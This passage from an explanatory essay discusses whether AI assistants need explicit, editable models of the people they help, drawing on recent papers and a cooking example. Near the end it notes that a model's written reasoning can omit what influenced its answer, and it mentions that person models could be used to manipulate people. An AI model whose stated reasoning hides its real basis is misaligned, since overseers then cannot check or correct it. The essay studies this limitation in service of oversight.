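An assistant that performs well may still be hard to understand or correct. *Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good "thought partner" should build explicit models of the person and the world, and contrasts this with training ever larger models on human text and feedback in the hope that an understanding of people emerges. People can inspect and edit a model written as a probabilistic program one part at a time. If Maya sees that the assistant has listed lasagne as her goal, she can delete that goal before the assistant opens the tomatoes. The program also gives each conclusion a probability, which helps the assistant decide whether to act or ask.

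One example is WatChat, a system that explains why a computer program produced a surprising result. It represents possible misconceptions as small, buggy programs and looks for one that would have led the programmer to expect a different result, so that it can explain that particular mistake. An assistant with an explicit model of Maya's beliefs could similarly tell her that 6 on the hob's new dial is hotter than 6 on the old one.

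A stated probability can still be wrong, as it was when the submodel left out Maya's belief about the cream. Inspecting the submodel helps only if someone notices what is missing. Collins and colleagues also warn that models of people can help someone mislead, monitor or manipulate those people. A network that predicts Maya well could be misused in the same way, and it would be harder to find out what the network had learned about her.

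In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose using a language model to suggest what a person might want or believe, and a separate, explicit record to store each suggestion with its evidence, uncertainty and history. The assistant would base its decisions on that record. This would avoid much of the manual work that older explicit models needed. It would also address a weakness that Mirsky and colleagues see in language models, which can give a plausible account of someone's intentions but may not keep it consistent or revise it properly when new evidence arrives.

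For example, the record might show that the assistant thinks Maya believes there is cream, based on her walk to the fridge at 6:10. When she looks inside at 6:12, the assistant can see that its evidence is out of date. If the only record is a long conversation, it has to work this out again each time.

Both papers present arguments and proposals rather than experiments, and several of the people who wrote them have built explicit models themselves. Collins, Wong and colleagues, who advocate explicit models, also recognise their limits. In *Meaningful Long-Term Thought Partnerships of Minds and Machines*, they say that researchers don't yet know how to extend formal models of other minds to partnerships that last for months, where anything might come up. They suggest that people may cope by making small theories of their partners, similar to task-specific submodels, and constantly revising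 them.

### Could a stronger language model do without one?

Explicit systems already rely on language models for much of the difficult work, including proposing the goals, choosing the relevant facts and often estimating the probabilities. A model that does all of this well may also be able to choose the right action directly. It wouldn't be limited to a fixed list of dishes, and no one would have to decide in advance whether to include the dishwasher. AssistanceZero is a small example of this, since its network, once trained, worked just as well without the search.

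Laidlaw and colleagues outline a way to train language models for this purpose. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant can't see, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed the task. Because the reward would depend on the whole conversation, the assistant would have a reason to ask questions when the request was unclear. Laidlaw and colleagues have not yet tested this method on language models.

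The direct comparisons can't settle whether an assistant needs an explicit model of the person, because none of them used the strongest language models now available. GOOD, AutoToM and LIRAS each had some advantage over language models used directly, but GOOD was tested only with small models, and AutoToM and LIRAS were compared with models from 2024 and 2025. StateForge's list did no better than a simple recap in one test. Empower's assistant had 8 billion parameters, and its simulations used a 27-billion-parameter model as the programmer.

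The explicit systems' advantage may shrink as language models improve. But better models could also write better lists and submodels, so a fair comparison would give both approaches the same strong model and amount of computation. Mirsky and colleagues recommend testing whether an explicit model helps an assistant anticipate people's needs, ask for clarification and recover from misunderstandings over time. Most comparisons so far have used short tasks or isolated questions.

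Even if a strong language model performed well without an explicit model of the person, people might still want one so that they could check and correct it. They could ask the language model to describe what Maya wants, but its actions might not depend on that description. Mirsky and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning can omit things that influenced its answer. AssistanceZero has a similar limitation. Its goal head predicts the house, but with the search switched off, the policy head chooses actions without using that prediction, so changing it would not change what the assistant builds. Players in the Minecraft study could correct the assistant by breaking a block, but only after the assistant had misplaced it. That delay does little harm when building a wall, but Maya needs to correct a mistake about the walnuts before her guest eats.
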